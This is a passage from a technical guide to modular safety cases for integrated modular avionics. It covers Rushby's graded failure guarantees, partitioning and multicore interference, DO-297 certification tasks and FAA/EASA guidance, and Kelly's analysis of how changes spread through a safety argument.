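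Rushby argues that a failed component can still meet a guarantee because it can have several parts that fail independently. If the controller's software fails, a mechanical backup might still meet the abnormal guarantee by controlling the engine or shutting it down safely.

Rushby assigns normal guarantees to level 0 and abnormal ones to higher levels, with higher numbers for worse conditions. He grades faults inside a component in a similar way. Each component also has two *fault hypotheses*. The internal one specifies the kinds, numbers and arrival rates of faults that may occur inside it. The external one specifies how the components it interacts with may fail. Engineers then have to establish three properties:

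- *Safe function*: the component performs its function safely under every combination of faults that the two hypotheses allow.
- *True guarantees*: under the same combinations, the component keeps at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- *Controlled failure*: if the component's internal faults are at level *i*, and every component it interacts with keeps a guarantee at level *i* or better, it also keeps a guarantee at level *i* or better.

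A component can meet its guarantees and still function unsafely. For example, an engine controller might meet every guarantee it gives the thrust reverser by sending accurate readings, yet endanger the aircraft by letting the engine overheat.

An incident in February 2005 shows what can happen when an abnormal guarantee is false. In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that ran critically short of usable fuel near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London and diverted to Amsterdam. Two computers monitored the fuel system, and the healthier one was supposed to send its outputs to the aircraft's data bus. Both had faults. The system selected the one that could not use the bus, and the backups did not take over because the computers had not indicated that both had failed. Rushby cites the incident as evidence against relying on certification standards alone. In terms of his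 earlier scheme, the backups depended on an accurate report of failure and did not receive one.

### One failed sensor, two outcomes

The engine controller and the thrust reverser can illustrate controlled failure. Suppose their teams agree on these guarantees:

| Level | Engine controller | Thrust reverser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps thrust within the limit for the reverser's position; sends correct, recent readings | Moves on command when thrust is safe; reports its position correctly |
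| 1 | Keeps thrust within the same limit; marks doubtful readings as invalid | May stay where it is; reports its position correctly |
| 2 | Reduces the engine to idle; may send no readings | Stays where it is; may send no reports |

Suppose a thrust sensor fails. The engineers class this as a level 1 fault inside the controller. The controller can still estimate thrust from the engine's fan speed. The estimate is good enough to keep thrust within its limit but not for the reverser, so the controller marks its readings as invalid.

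The reverser responds by staying where it is, and continues to report its position. The controller needs those reports to choose the right thrust limit, and at level 1 it needs nothing else from the reverser. Both components therefore remain at level 1. The crew still have the engine but cannot use that reverser on landing, and the aircraft's safety case must show that this is acceptable.

If the reverser's software instead waited for a valid thrust reading before doing anything else, including reporting the reverser's position, its level 1 guarantee would no longer include position reports. When the sensor failed, the reports would stop. The controller could not then choose a thrust limit and would reduce the engine to idle, so the aircraft would lose that engine's power because of one failed sensor.

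Both designs have the same guarantees at level 0, so engineers who checked only normal operation would find no difference between them. The second design fails the controlled failure check because a level 1 fault in the controller drops it to level 2, even though the reverser keeps its level 1 guarantee. Rushby calls this kind of regression a "domino effect". The teams could stop it by having the reverser report its position on a fixed schedule, or by giving the controller its own position sensor.

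If every component passes the check, the step-by-step argument from the previous section extends to failures. Suppose the worst internal fault in the system is at level *i*, and every component starts at level *i* or better. No component can then be the first to fall below level *i*, because its own faults are no worse than that level and its neighbours' guarantees are still at that level or better. In 2001, Rushby left the formal analysis of his three properties for future work.

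The levels also reduce the number of checks. Ten components with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, but checking each component once at each level takes 30 checks. This reduction is possible only if better guarantees also satisfy the assumptions made at worse levels. In the table, for example, a fully working reverser still provides the position reports that a level 1 controller needs.

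The faulty reverser design breaks Rushby's recommended rule that a component should not let another control its progress. Engineers can break this rule while trying to make a system more reliable. For instance, they might make the controller wait for the reverser to acknowledge each reading. If the reverser then fails, the controller may wait forever. Rushby prefers interfaces in which the sender writes its data and carries on, and the receiver copes if nothing new has arrived. The receiver commonly sets the stored value to zero after reading it, so that it can tell next time whether the sender has replaced it.

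### What partitioning protects

The table of guarantees has no entry for a faulty controller program that overwrites the reverser's memory. Rushby relies on partitioning to prevent such overwriting. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) sets a "gold standard" for partitioning, which is that a shared system should stop faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices and each communication has a dedicated line.

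A program cannot provide this protection for itself. The reverser team could add code that checks the program's memory for damage, but a fault elsewhere could damage that code too, or deprive it of processor time. A promise from the controller team would not help either, because it matters most when the controller program is faulty, and it may not hold then.

Rushby recommends partitioning even between programs developed to the same high standard. A program that writes into another's memory may still work perfectly itself, so tests of its own function may not reveal the fault.

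The processor's memory management unit checks or translates each address that a program uses. A small trusted program called the *kernel* sets up the unit so that each partition can change only its own memory. When the kernel switches between partitions, it also saves and restores the processor's internal registers, so that one program does not resume with another's values. Engineers can instead insert checks into the programs' code, which reportedly increases running time by about 4%. However, radiation can flip a bit in an address after the check. It can also corrupt the memory management unit, and then a whole partition may start using the wrong memory.

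**Processor time.** The kernel sets a timer before it starts a partition, and takes back control when the time runs out. It might give a partition 20 milliseconds in every 100. Under ARINC 653, a standard interface between avionics programs and the operating system, the integrator supplies a table of time slots and the operating system repeats it (Krodel and Romanski, 2007, *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*). Timers offer little protection if the kernel is faulty. On the Magellan spacecraft, according to Rushby, a design fault in the kernel left a program in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer meant to catch such loops.

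A program may still hold a shared device when its scheduled time ends, leave the device in a state that other programs cannot use, or send it a harmful command. Rushby attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to a software fault that sent garbage over an unprotected bus, where a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. He recommends that each device that accepts commands from several programs be controlled by a separate partition, which checks those commands. Devices that write directly to memory need further restrictions, because they may bypass the memory management unit.

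A faulty computer on a network may transmit constantly or while other computers are transmitting. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby explains that the only protection is to put components between each computer and the network that limit when or how often the computer can transmit. These components can fail too, so their design also needs strong evidence.

Partitioning does not protect programs from the failure of a processor they share. Krodel and Romanski consider two systems that could substitute for each other in an emergency, one for air traffic control and one for flight management. If both run on a single platform and the platform fails, the crew may lose both. Engineers therefore have to duplicate the hardware and decide which functions may share it.

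### Wrong data on the right path

Partitioning works better against some interactions than others. The second section separated intentional interactions from unintentional ones, a distinction Kelly takes from the European railway standard ENV 50129. Partitioning can block unintentional interactions through shared resources, such as overwritten memory.

The "babbling" processor from the same section is a mixed case. It has a legitimate connection to the shared bus, so engineers cannot remove the path. They need a network guard to limit how much the processor transmits, and guarantees from the other components about how they will behave if messages are late or missing.

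Partitioning can keep the path for intentional interactions intact, but it cannot make the data correct. If the controller calculates the wrong thrust, a well-partitioned platform will still deliver that value promptly and uncorrupted. Rushby gives an example from computer security, in which secret data may reach an unclassified system only through a program that removes the sensitive parts. Partitioning can ensure that no data bypasses this program, but not that the program removes the right parts.

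Programs can also interact through the machine they control, which engineers call the *plant*. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* quotes Lambregts's account of older aircraft, where the autothrottle controlled speed and the autopilot controlled the flight path. A change in thrust disturbed the flight path, and the autopilot's correction then disturbed the speed, so the two functions constantly upset each other, especially in turbulence. They already ran on separate computers, so even perfect partitioning would not have prevented this. The engineers needed an argument about how the two functions behave together on that aircraft.

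### Processors with several cores

A single-core processor runs only one partition at a time, and a timer can prevent it from using another partition's time. A multicore processor can run several partitions at once on different cores, but these partitions may still share memory, the connections to it, and the *cache*, a small, fast store for data that programs use often.

Suppose the reverser program normally finishes in 15 milliseconds and has a 20-millisecond slot. A program on another core starts using memory heavily and displaces the reverser's data from the shared cache. The reverser program must then fetch that data from slower memory and wait while the hardware serves the other core. If it needs 24 milliseconds, it misses its deadline, even though the other program stayed within its own time slot and did not access the reverser's data.

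The US and European regulators address this problem in nearly identical guidance, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). Both describe one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but manufacturers may propose another. The guidance applies if at least two cores are active and either the processor or any program on it has assurance level A, B or C, the three most demanding.

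At levels A and B, the applicant has to:

- identify the *interference channels*, the properties of the platform through which programs may disturb each other, and verify the protection against them;
- allocate the processor's resources and verify that the programs' worst-case demands do not exceed them;
- verify that every program works correctly and has enough time when all the software is running;
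- test the exchange of data and control between programs, including through shared memory;
- detect and handle failures in the processor, and contain their effects within the equipment that holds it.

For the last of these, the regulators suggest a *safety net* that is independent of the processor, such as a monitor on separate hardware that detects misbehaviour whatever its cause.

The guidance also allows engineers to verify programs separately, but only after the applicant shows that the platform has robust resource and time partitioning. Robust resource partitioning means that a partition cannot contaminate another's storage or use more than its share of resources, and that a failure of hardware used by only one partition does not harm the others. Robust time partitioning means that no partition exceeds its allotted time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or busy. In the example,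 the reverser program would break this condition by taking 24 milliseconds, even though the program on the other core caused the delay.

If a platform has both kinds of partitioning, each supplier may test its program and measure its longest running time separately from the programs on the other cores. On other platforms, suppliers may do this only for software that the applicant has shown to be protected from interference. The applicant must test the rest on the real processor, with all the software running in its final configuration. A new program on one core may require new tests of programs on the others, which removes much of the benefit of a modular safety case.

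The requirements are lighter at level C. If the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis but must then test all the programs together. The guidance does not cover systems that move programs freely between cores during operation, although an applicant may be able to justify switching between arrangements that it has approved in advance.

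### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer of a modular safety case needs evidence about failures as well as normal operation. The evidence in the right-hand column below may be sound, but it does not establish the claim.

| Claim | Evidence to request | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the hazardous interactions | A hazard analysis of the whole aircraft, including physical damage and interactions through the plant | A complete set of interface specifications |
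| A component keeps its abnormal guarantees | Tests that introduce the faults in its hypotheses, with reasons for excluding other faults | Tests of the component in normal operation |
| Failures do not cascade | A comparison of assumptions and guarantees for every component at every level | A separate failure analysis from each supplier |
| Partitions contain faults | Analysis of the actual processor and kernel, and tests in which faulty programs try to disturb others | A certificate of compliance with an interface standard |
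| Programs on a multicore processor finish in time | Running times from the real processor under heavy interference | Running times with the other cores idle, before anyone has verified partitioning |

Compliance with a standard can be especially misleading. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning from ARINC 653 that compliance does not assure robust partitioning. The standard defines the services a partitioned system offers to programs, but the strength of the partitions depends on the hardware, the kernel and their settings. According to Rushby, the settings for a shared avionics system can fill many megabytes. A reviewer should therefore also ask how the manufacturer knows that the settings on the aircraft match the ones its engineers analysed.

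For multicore processors, the regulators warn that simulations are less likely to reveal errors than tests on the real processor, partly because the interference depends on proprietary internal mechanisms. Matthews and VanderLeest (2021), in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, propose verifying the partitions with interference generators, programs that deliberately place heavy demands on shared resources. If the reverser program still finishes within 20 milliseconds while generators occupy the other cores, its supplier has some evidence that real programs will not delay it too much. But a generator tests only the channels its author chose to load. The reviewer should compare the generators with the list of interference channels, and ask why the engineers believe no real combination of programs could cause a longer delay.

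## Having modules accepted one at a time under DO-297

A supplier that has shown one part of a system to be sound wants regulators to recognise that work, so that each aircraft project using the part doesn't have to present the same evidence again. DO-297 describes how to earn this recognition in stages for integrated modular avionics (IMA). RTCA, an American organisation that develops technical guidance for aviation, published it in November 2005. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-124 in July 2007.

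DO-297 sets objectives for developing and certifying these systems and describes the *life-cycle data* that show whether a project has met them, such as plans, requirements, test results and records of which versions the engineers tested. It does not require a safety case in GSN. A company can write one, but regulators who apply DO-297 assess the project against the objectives.

### Modules and roles

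In DO-297, a *module* is a piece of hardware, software or both that provides resources to the programs on a shared computer. It may contain smaller modules. The operating system is a module, but the thrust reverser program is an *application*. In Kelly's safety case architecture, each application has its own module of argument. Calling the DO-297 kind a "platform module" avoids confusing the two.

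DO-297 defines six roles, which Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, describe in detail:

- *Platform and module suppliers* provide the computer, its operating system and other shared services.
- *Application suppliers* provide the programs that perform aircraft functions.
- The *IMA system integrator* puts the applications on the platform and allocates resources to them.
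- The *certification applicant*, often the aircraft manufacturer, has to show that the aircraft meets the regulations.
- The *certification authority*, such as the FAA or EASA, decides whether to approve it.
- The *maintenance organisation* keeps the aircraft and its avionics safe in service.

One company may take several of these roles. When different companies take them, the integrator may know little about how a thrust reverser works, so it has to rely on the reverser's supplier for evidence about the function. The supplier relies on the integrator for the promised processor time and data.

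### Six tasks, from supplier to aircraft

DO-297 divides the work into six tasks. The first four lead to the approval of a new system on an aircraft, and the other two deal with later changes and reuse.

| Task | Subject | Who supplies the data | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform module | Its supplier | The module meets its requirements and provides the services in its documentation |
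| 2 | Application | Its supplier | The application works on the platform and respects the platform's conditions of use |
| 3 | IMA system | The integrator | All the applications together respect those conditions, and each receives the resources it needs |
| 4 | Aircraft | The certification applicant | The installed system meets the aircraft's requirements |
| 5 | Change | The developer of the changed part, with those who integrate it | The new version works in the system and has no unacceptable effects elsewhere |
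| 6 | Reuse | The original developer and the new user | The earlier evidence applies to the new project |

Suppose a company supplies the thrust reverser program for a new airliner. Before it can finish Task 2, another company, the platform supplier, has to complete Task 1. The platform supplier begins with a plan for having its module accepted. At the end, it gives the integrator an index of the exact versions it tested, a summary of what it achieved, a data sheet and instructions for users.

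The platform supplier may not know which aircraft functions its computer will run. Krodel and Romanski explain that the supplier can identify possible failures, such as overheating, but can't judge how dangerous they would be without knowing more about the aircraft. It therefore has to know or assume how critical the most critical application will be, and develop the shared parts to that standard.

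The instructions set out the platform's *usage domain*, which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect for the module to keep its documented characteristics. Suppose no call to the operating system takes longer than 0.2 milliseconds, and the platform delivers every message within 10 milliseconds as long as the applications together send no more than 1,000 messages a second. The reverser team can use these figures without examining the operating system's code, but it has to check that its own program respects the conditions.

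In Task 2, the reverser team tests its program on the platform, without the other applications. The program's own code takes at most 13 milliseconds. Its ten calls to the operating system together add at most 2 milliseconds, so the program finishes within 15 milliseconds and fits the 20-millisecond slot the integrator promised. The team also records that the program sends 200 messages a second and needs thrust readings no more than 50 milliseconds old.

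The integrator can rely on the team's tests of the reverser's function, but must check that the finished system provides the conditions under which those tests were run. Krodel and Romanski therefore recommend that the supplier and integrator agree on memory, timing and other resources beforehand, so that the supplier can test with the settings the aircraft will use. The team also needs to know from the aircraft's safety assessment how serious a reverser failure would be, because this determines how rigorously the team must develop the software.

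Task 3 can reveal problems that nobody could see in Task 2. Suppose the airliner's platform runs six applications, each sending 200 messages a second. Each is well within the limit of 1,000, but together they send 1,200, so the platform's guarantee to deliver messages within 10 milliseconds no longer applies. Readings that are already 30 milliseconds old when the engine controller sends them may be more than 50 milliseconds old when they reach the reverser.

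The integrator could reduce the traffic or ask the platform supplier for evidence that delivery is still fast enough at 1,200 messages a second. The integrator must also confirm that the platform's settings give each application the time, memory and connections it requires.

The platform determines whether the integrator must test every application again with all the others present. EASA allows applicants to integrate and verify applications independently if they take account of the platform's partitioning and resource management, although it acknowledges that one passage of ED-124 can be read as requiring integration with the full set. DO-297 calls a system *composable* if adding an application does not invalidate any requirement already verified for another. The example platform could be composable up to 1,000 messages a second but not beyond.

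In Task 4, the certification applicant installs the system on the aircraft. The applicant can use the evidence from the first three tasks, but has to check whatever depends on the installation, including the temperature and vibration at the computer's location, the crew's use of the system, and the effects of failures on the aircraft. For functions essential to continued safe flight and landing, the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) recommends lightning tests with the wiring, hardware and software that the aircraft will have. The FAA also warns that moving a GPS card within the equipment might invalidate the card's earlier environmental tests.

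If the reverser team later corrects an error in its program, Task 5 applies. The team and the integrator analyse what the change may affect, put the new version into the system and repeat the necessary tests. The applicant can keep using earlier evidence where the analysis shows it still holds. EASA recommends that the companies agree on how to tell each other about changes. It also applies the same process during development once one company has delivered a part for others to use.

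Task 6 covers reusing a program on a second aircraft. According to the FAA, DO-297 allows engineers to reuse earlier software evidence only if the program runs on the same hardware and operates in the same way. A processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware. If the second aircraft has a newer processor, the new applicant has to ensure that the software meets all the relevant objectives on that processor and explain how they will show this. In 2010, the FAA thought new projects would probably have different hardware because parts go out of production so quickly.

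Environmental evidence has similar limits. A computer may have passed vibration tests for an airliner, but a helicopter may shake it harder. The new integrator has to compare the test conditions with those on the new aircraft and either justify any difference or test again.

The FAA expects companies to complete the tasks in order. It does not accept an application until it has accepted the platform modules underneath, or a system until it has accepted all its applications. EASA is more flexible and lets companies do some of Task 3 during Task 2 or postpone it to Task 4, provided they meet all the objectives.

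EASA also allows a supplier to develop a platform before the aircraft's functions are final. Read strictly, ED-124 would require engineers to validate requirements one level at a time, from the aircraft down. EASA accepts the opposite direction too, in which the supplier publishes the platform's rules and the integrator later shows that the system follows those rules and that the rules satisfy the system's requirements. Otherwise, a supplier could hardly develop a general-purpose platform for customers it doesn't yet have.

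### Acceptance and approval

*Acceptance* means the authority acknowledges that a module, application or system meets its defined requirements. *Approval* for installation requires the applicant to show that the aircraft or engine meets the regulations with the system installed. Regulators certify the aircraft as a whole, so acceptance of a part earns the applicant credit towards approval but doesn't permit anyone to fly with the part.

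The 2013 circular allows a company to request a formal letter of acceptance for a platform module or an application. The letter is optional, and not having one does not affect the aircraft's approval. It is meant to help other projects reuse the part without resubmitting all the evidence. The FAA does not issue these letters for complete IMA systems or their installation on an aircraft.

A supplier can get a letter for a platform only if an aircraft or engine certification project is using it. The FAA normally issues letters after it has certified the first aircraft, although it may do so earlier for an operating system or generic hardware that does not depend on the installation. A letter therefore mainly helps later projects and other projects running alongside the first.

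The applicant may use the accepted part on a second aircraft without a further review of the original evidence if the part is unchanged, the new use stays within the limitations in the letter, and the FAA engineer on the new project has no concerns. The FAA can still ask to see the original evidence if it has a specific question that it cannot answer another way.

The letter does not cover any revised version of the part. The FAA can cancel a letter, for example if the part contributed to an accident or if its developers worked from requirements that turn out to be dangerously incomplete. Other projects then cannot reuse that version until the developer has dealt with the problem. Cancellation does not ground aircraft that already have the part. If those aircraft need modification, the FAA issues a separate order called an airworthiness directive.

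### Passing on limitations and open problems

A user can only respect a limitation that it knows about. The 2013 circular therefore requires a data sheet with each request for a letter. Among other things, the data sheet should contain:

- the assumptions the developer made;
- the usage domain and any limitations;
- the interfaces and the computer on which the software will run;
- technical and policy problems that arose during the first acceptance, and how the FAA and the applicant resolved them;
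- the work that the integrator or applicant still has to do.

The last item matters because a supplier often cannot meet every objective alone. For example, the developer of a general-purpose operating system may be unable to trace its requirements back to those of a particular aircraft. Krodel and Romanski recommend recording full, partial or no credit for each objective. If credit is partial, the record should state what remains and which company will do it.

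A part must also come with records of its known faults, called *open problem reports*. Suppose the platform supplier discovers that the operating system occasionally delivers an old message after a restart. The supplier might advise application developers to check the time on each message. The reverser program already does this, so it would reject an old thrust reading, but another application on the same computer might have no such check.

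EASA asks applicants to assess how each open problem affects shared resources, and then how it affects every aircraft function that uses them. If there is a workaround, applicants should include it in the instructions for users, show that it works and make sure that the affected teams have adopted it. EASA also recommends a common scale for classifying problems, since each company may have its own. The FAA provides separate guidance in *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022).

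Limitations continue to matter after the aircraft enters service. Airlines keep spare parts, and each part may exist in several versions. Some combinations of versions may not be approved, even if every version has been approved for some aircraft. The FAA strongly recommends that the IMA system check its own configuration automatically and warn staff of an invalid combination in a way that prevents the aircraft from departing until they correct it. If the check depends on maintenance staff instead, the applicant has to explain how the process handles their likely mistakes.

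### How these records compare with safety case contracts

Krodel and Romanski use the word *commitment* for anything about one part that requires another part to communicate or act. Commitments include assumptions, limitations and restrictions on performance. Krodel and Romanski suggest a single document for the whole system that lists all the commitments or points to where they are recorded. Someone then has to verify that the other parts have met them.

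This document is the nearest equivalent to a set of safety case contracts. The two kinds of record contain much of the same information:

| In a safety case | Nearest equivalent under DO-297 |
|---|---|
| Public goal | A documented characteristic of a part, such as delivery within 10 milliseconds |
| Context | The usage domain, limitations and tested configuration |
| Goal requiring support | An assumption about another part, or an objective that its supplier has only partly met |
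| Contract between modules | A commitment, with evidence that another company has met it |

The main difference is that a safety case contract has to explain why the supporting claims are enough. For the reverser, it would contain the sum showing that thrust readings arrive in time, and the condition about 1,000 messages, because the delivery time depends on it. The FAA's list for the data sheet includes the assumptions and limitations, but not an argument that connects them to another supplier's claim.

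Engineers following DO-297 would have to consider the same facts in Task 3, but their reasoning might be spread across a timing analysis, a network configuration and a test report. Someone who later wanted to raise the message limit would have to find all three to see why the limit matters to the thrust reverser.

DO-297 sets the same objectives for every project, which makes it easier for a regulator to notice that a team has missed one. The goals in a safety case are specific to the system, so they show more clearly what its safety depends on, but the people writing them may leave something out. A company could combine the two methods by citing the records it produces for DO-297 as evidence in its safety case contracts.

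### What the FAA and EASA recognise in 2026

Neither regulator makes DO-297 compulsory. Each recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, together with some additions of its own.

The FAA issued its circular, AC 20-170, in October 2010 and amended it as Change 1 in November 2013. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* web page lists the amended version. In May 2026, the agency published a draft replacement, AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*. The deadline for comments was 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), an association of aircraft repair companies. The draft would cancel the 2013 circular, which remains in force until the FAA issues a final version. Anyone starting a project should check whether the final version has been issued.

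EASA adopted its own guidance, AMC 20-170, in 2018, and the FAA's 2026 draft follows it closely. Both refer to the original edition of DO-297 or ED-124. The FAA's draft cites the November 2005 text and mentions no revision in progress, although there could be one. Both regulators consider DO-297's cybersecurity provisions inadequate and tell applicants to use newer standards instead.

The 2013 circular and EASA's guidance differ most over letters of acceptance. EASA says such letters are not feasible under its system, and that credit granted in one aircraft's certification does not formally carry over to another product. An applicant can reuse the earlier evidence, but remains fully responsible for showing that it applies. The applicant may then agree with EASA to leave out some reviews.

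The FAA does not issue letters to companies based outside the United States, so a letter never fully met the needs of a platform supplier with customers on both sides of the Atlantic. The FAA's 2026 draft describes three ways to earn credit, and letters are not among them. The applicant can build up evidence during the project, reuse evidence from an earlier project, or claim formal credit through a *technical standard order* (TSO).

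A TSO sets a minimum standard for a type of equipment, and a manufacturer can obtain an authorisation under it without being the aircraft's certification applicant. TSO-C153 covered only hardware for IMA systems. Its successor, TSO-C153a, covers platforms as well as modules, and the new TSO-C214 covers applications together with an authorised platform or module. EASA's equivalents are ETSO-2C153 and ETSO-C214.

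| Authorisation | Credit the applicant can claim | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| TSO-C153a | Task 1 for the platform or module | Tasks 2 and 3, installation, and anything postponed to Task 4 |
| TSO-C214, open class | Task 1, and Task 2 for applications that the new work does not affect | Task 2 for new or affected applications, Task 3, and installation |
| TSO-C214, closed class | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Installation on the aircraft |

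Customers can still add applications to a product in the open class but not to one in the closed class, so a closed product is treated much like a conventional box with a fixed function. For all three, the applicant has to explain exactly how much credit it is claiming.

Suppose the reverser program is already part of an open-class product, and the airliner's manufacturer wants to add a brake monitor. The manufacturer may be able to keep the credit for the reverser program if it shows that the monitor does not disrupt resource allocation, partitioning or fault detection. It must also complete Tasks 2 and 3 for the monitor.

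Authorisation does not show that the equipment suits a particular aircraft. Both regulators warn that an authorised platform may be technically inadequate for the system the applicant intends. The applicant must compare the system's needs with the platform's instructions, and either disable unused functions or ensure that they don't interfere with the others.

### Documented difficulties and the evidence of savings

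Krodel and Romanski did their research between 2003 and 2006, partly by interviewing suppliers of platforms, operating systems and applications. They concluded that commitments were difficult to manage because they involved every role, from the operating system supplier to the maintenance organisation. They also warned that integration and configuration control could become unmanageable.

Some of the difficulties come from the number of companies involved. Each may record requirements and faults with its own tools, so an integrator can struggle to trace one requirement through the whole system. The cause of a fault can be equally hard to find. If the reverser program misses a deadline, the error may be in the program, the operating system or the settings. Krodel and Romanski note that a scheduling error discovered at this stage could void the credit for an operating system that the authority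 had already accepted.

Timing was a particular problem because even when programs take turns on a single core, one can leave the cache in a state that slows the next. Krodel and Romanski found that engineers might be unable to establish the longest running time of software that made heavy use of the operating system. In such cases, they considered it difficult or even impossible to verify that programs were properly separated in time. Later guidance on multicore processors addresses a harder version of this problem.

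They also left open whether regulators should accept platform modules before the supplier has validated their interfaces in an integrated system. The FAA's circular later set out a process for issuing letters, but the FAA usually waits until the first aircraft is certified to issue one, which limits how much early acceptance can help.

Reuse can fail for commercial reasons as well. The next integrator often needs more data than the acceptance letter contains, but the original supplier may not want to give its designs to another company. The FAA suggests that the supplier place the data with a third party instead. It also advises the companies to agree at the start of the first project on who may use the evidence later.

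A component may also have features that its first user never needed. In one of Krodel and Romanski's examples, the developers of a highly critical system use an operating system but not its file storage. If a later project needs file storage, the earlier acceptance may help little, because there may be no evidence that the file storage works.

The FAA says that reusing accepted parts reduces the effort of certification, but its 2013 circular gives no figures. Krodel and Romanski don't measure the savings either, and they warn that poor planning or an unforeseen use can cancel them out. Preparing a part for reuse may also require more documentation than a single project needs. For example, if the extra preparation takes 1,000 hours and each later project saves 400, the supplier and its customers don't recover those hours until the third reuse. If the processor goes out of production after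 the second, they have spent 200 hours more than they saved. Krodel and Romanski therefore recommend estimating the return before developing a part for reuse.

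## Changing or reusing a module

DO-297's tasks for changing and reusing parts both require engineers to work out which earlier evidence still holds. A modular safety case should make this easier, because its interfaces and contracts record what each part of the argument relies on.

### Finding what a change affects

Kelly starts from a five-step procedure for maintaining conventional safety cases:

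1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case.
2. Express the challenge in terms of the argument, by identifying the claims, context or evidence that may no longer be valid.
3. Follow the links in the argument to find what else depends on them.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair.

Jaradat and colleagues count changes to the system, changes in how or where people operate it, and events in service as challenges to a safety case. For example, a run of sensor failures may contradict a failure rate in the safety case even though nobody has altered the sensor.

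Modules help most at step 3, because engineers can follow the links to the module's boundary and check the contracts there. If the module still offers every claim that others rely on, in a context at least as broad, and needs nothing more from them, the engineers can leave the other modules alone. This test resembles the one for replacing a component, where the new component's contract must assume no more than the old one's and guarantee at least as much. If a contract no longer holds, the engineers reopen the module on the other side of it and continue following the links from there.

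Suppose a new version of the engine controller sends readings that are up to 35 milliseconds old, instead of 30. The controller team has to repeat its timing tests, because the old results came from the old software. The public goal of the controller's module has also changed, so the engineers check its contract with the thrust reverser's module. The platform still delivers messages within 10 milliseconds, so readings arrive at most 45 milliseconds old. The reverser can accept readings up to 50 milliseconds old, so the engineers update the contract and don't need to change the reverser's module.

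If the new controller's readings could be 45 milliseconds old at sending, they might be 55 milliseconds old on arrival, and the contract would fail. Kelly points out that interfaces also help with the repair in step 4 by showing which properties it must preserve. The engineers could make the controller or the network faster, which would leave the reverser's claim intact. Otherwise, they would have to reopen the reverser's module and find out whether the reverser is safe with older readings.

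This procedure finds only effects that follow recorded dependencies. If the new controller program also slows the reverser program by competing for a shared cache, checking the claims about thrust readings will not reveal the slowdown. For such effects, the engineers rely on the platform's partitioning argument, and they must confirm that the new program still meets that argument's conditions.

### Three changes to a four-module case

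Kelly uses a small safety case to show how far different changes spread. Its top-level module relies on three others, which cover application A, application B and the interactions between them. The modules for A and B also rely on the interactions module for the claim that each application is safe from the other.

A *local* change requires revising only one module. Kelly's example is a rewrite of application A, perhaps with some new functions, that still meets all the obligations in its contracts. If A is the engine controller, its team might reorganise the code and log more faults without changing how the controller limits thrust or communicates.

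In the second scenario, the new version of A interacts with B differently. Suppose the controller now sends readings twice as often. Engineers have to revise A's module and re-examine the interactions module. If the reverser program uses only the latest reading, the extra ones may do no harm, and B's module can stay as it is. If the program stores every reading until it can process it, the store may overflow, and B's module needs revision too. Kelly calls this a *non-local* change because it spreads to several modules.

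The third scenario is a new memory-management scheme that gives applications new ways to interfere with each other by accident. For example, it might let programs share an area of memory to exchange data faster. Engineers have to revise the interactions module, and they may no longer be able to give A and B the same assurances. The modules about A and B and the top-level claim about interactions may then need changes too. This is an *architectural* change, which can affect most or all of the safety case.

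The amount of new code is therefore a poor guide to how much of the argument engineers must re-examine. Rewriting an entire application may affect one module, while a small change to the memory settings may affect all four.

Kelly also estimates the effects of changes on the 14-module safety case for a shared aircraft computer:

| Change | Modules to write or revise | Modules left alone |
|---|---|---|
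| Modify application A | Application A | 13 |
| Add application C | A new module for C; application interactions; specific configuration | 12 |
| Introduce a new type of hardware | Hardware, interaction integrity and any others that deal specifically with the hardware | Kelly gives no number |

These are design estimates, not measurements, and Kelly calls them illustrative. They hold only if the revised modules keep their interfaces and the platform can accommodate the change. If application C pushed the message traffic over the platform's limit, for example, the engineers might have to reopen the module on resources as well.

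The number of modules also doesn't show how much work a change takes. If a computer already runs ten applications, adding an eleventh creates ten new pairs that might interact. A single module covers all the interactions between applications, and it may take longer to revise than several of the others combined.

### The mission-computer trial

According to Fenn and colleagues, the companies in the Industrial Avionics Working Group found that the cost of recertifying all but the most trivial changes depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted modular safety cases to make the cost depend on the size of the change instead, so that companies would not have to save up changes and certify them in batches. Fenn and colleagues illustrate this aim with a sketched graph but give no numbers.

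The Ministry of Defence funded the group's mission-computer trial on an aircraft it was buying from BAE Systems. To limit risk, the project kept relying on its conventional safety case, which the modular one could replace once the method matured. The trial covered only the software, not the wider system or the aircraft.

For each relevant part of the software, the group recorded the properties that part guaranteed and what those guarantees depended on. These records, which the group called *dependency-guarantee relationships*, closely resemble assume-guarantee contracts. One part's guarantee could meet another's dependency, so the relationships formed chains through the software. After a change, engineers would find the affected guarantees and dependencies and recertify only those.

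The group had chosen its module boundaries with likely changes in mind, but Fenn and colleagues do not report that it made any of those changes. In 2007, it was still developing its process for certifying changes. The trial therefore showed that engineers could build a modular safety case for a real mission computer, but not that they could update it cheaply.

The group derived its records from an existing design, and expected greater benefits from starting early enough to influence the design. It also looked for dependencies by hand. Fenn and colleagues considered this adequate for the level of assurance the software needed, but recommended more formal methods for higher-risk systems. If engineers miss a dependency, they may wrongly conclude that a change does not affect the guarantee that depends on the missed link.

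The method also requires more analysis at the start, but Fenn and colleagues do not quantify the cost. They expect it to be worthwhile mainly for large, complex systems with clear internal boundaries. Even the full cost of recertifying a change to a small system may be too low to justify the extra analysis.

### Finding evidence that is out of date

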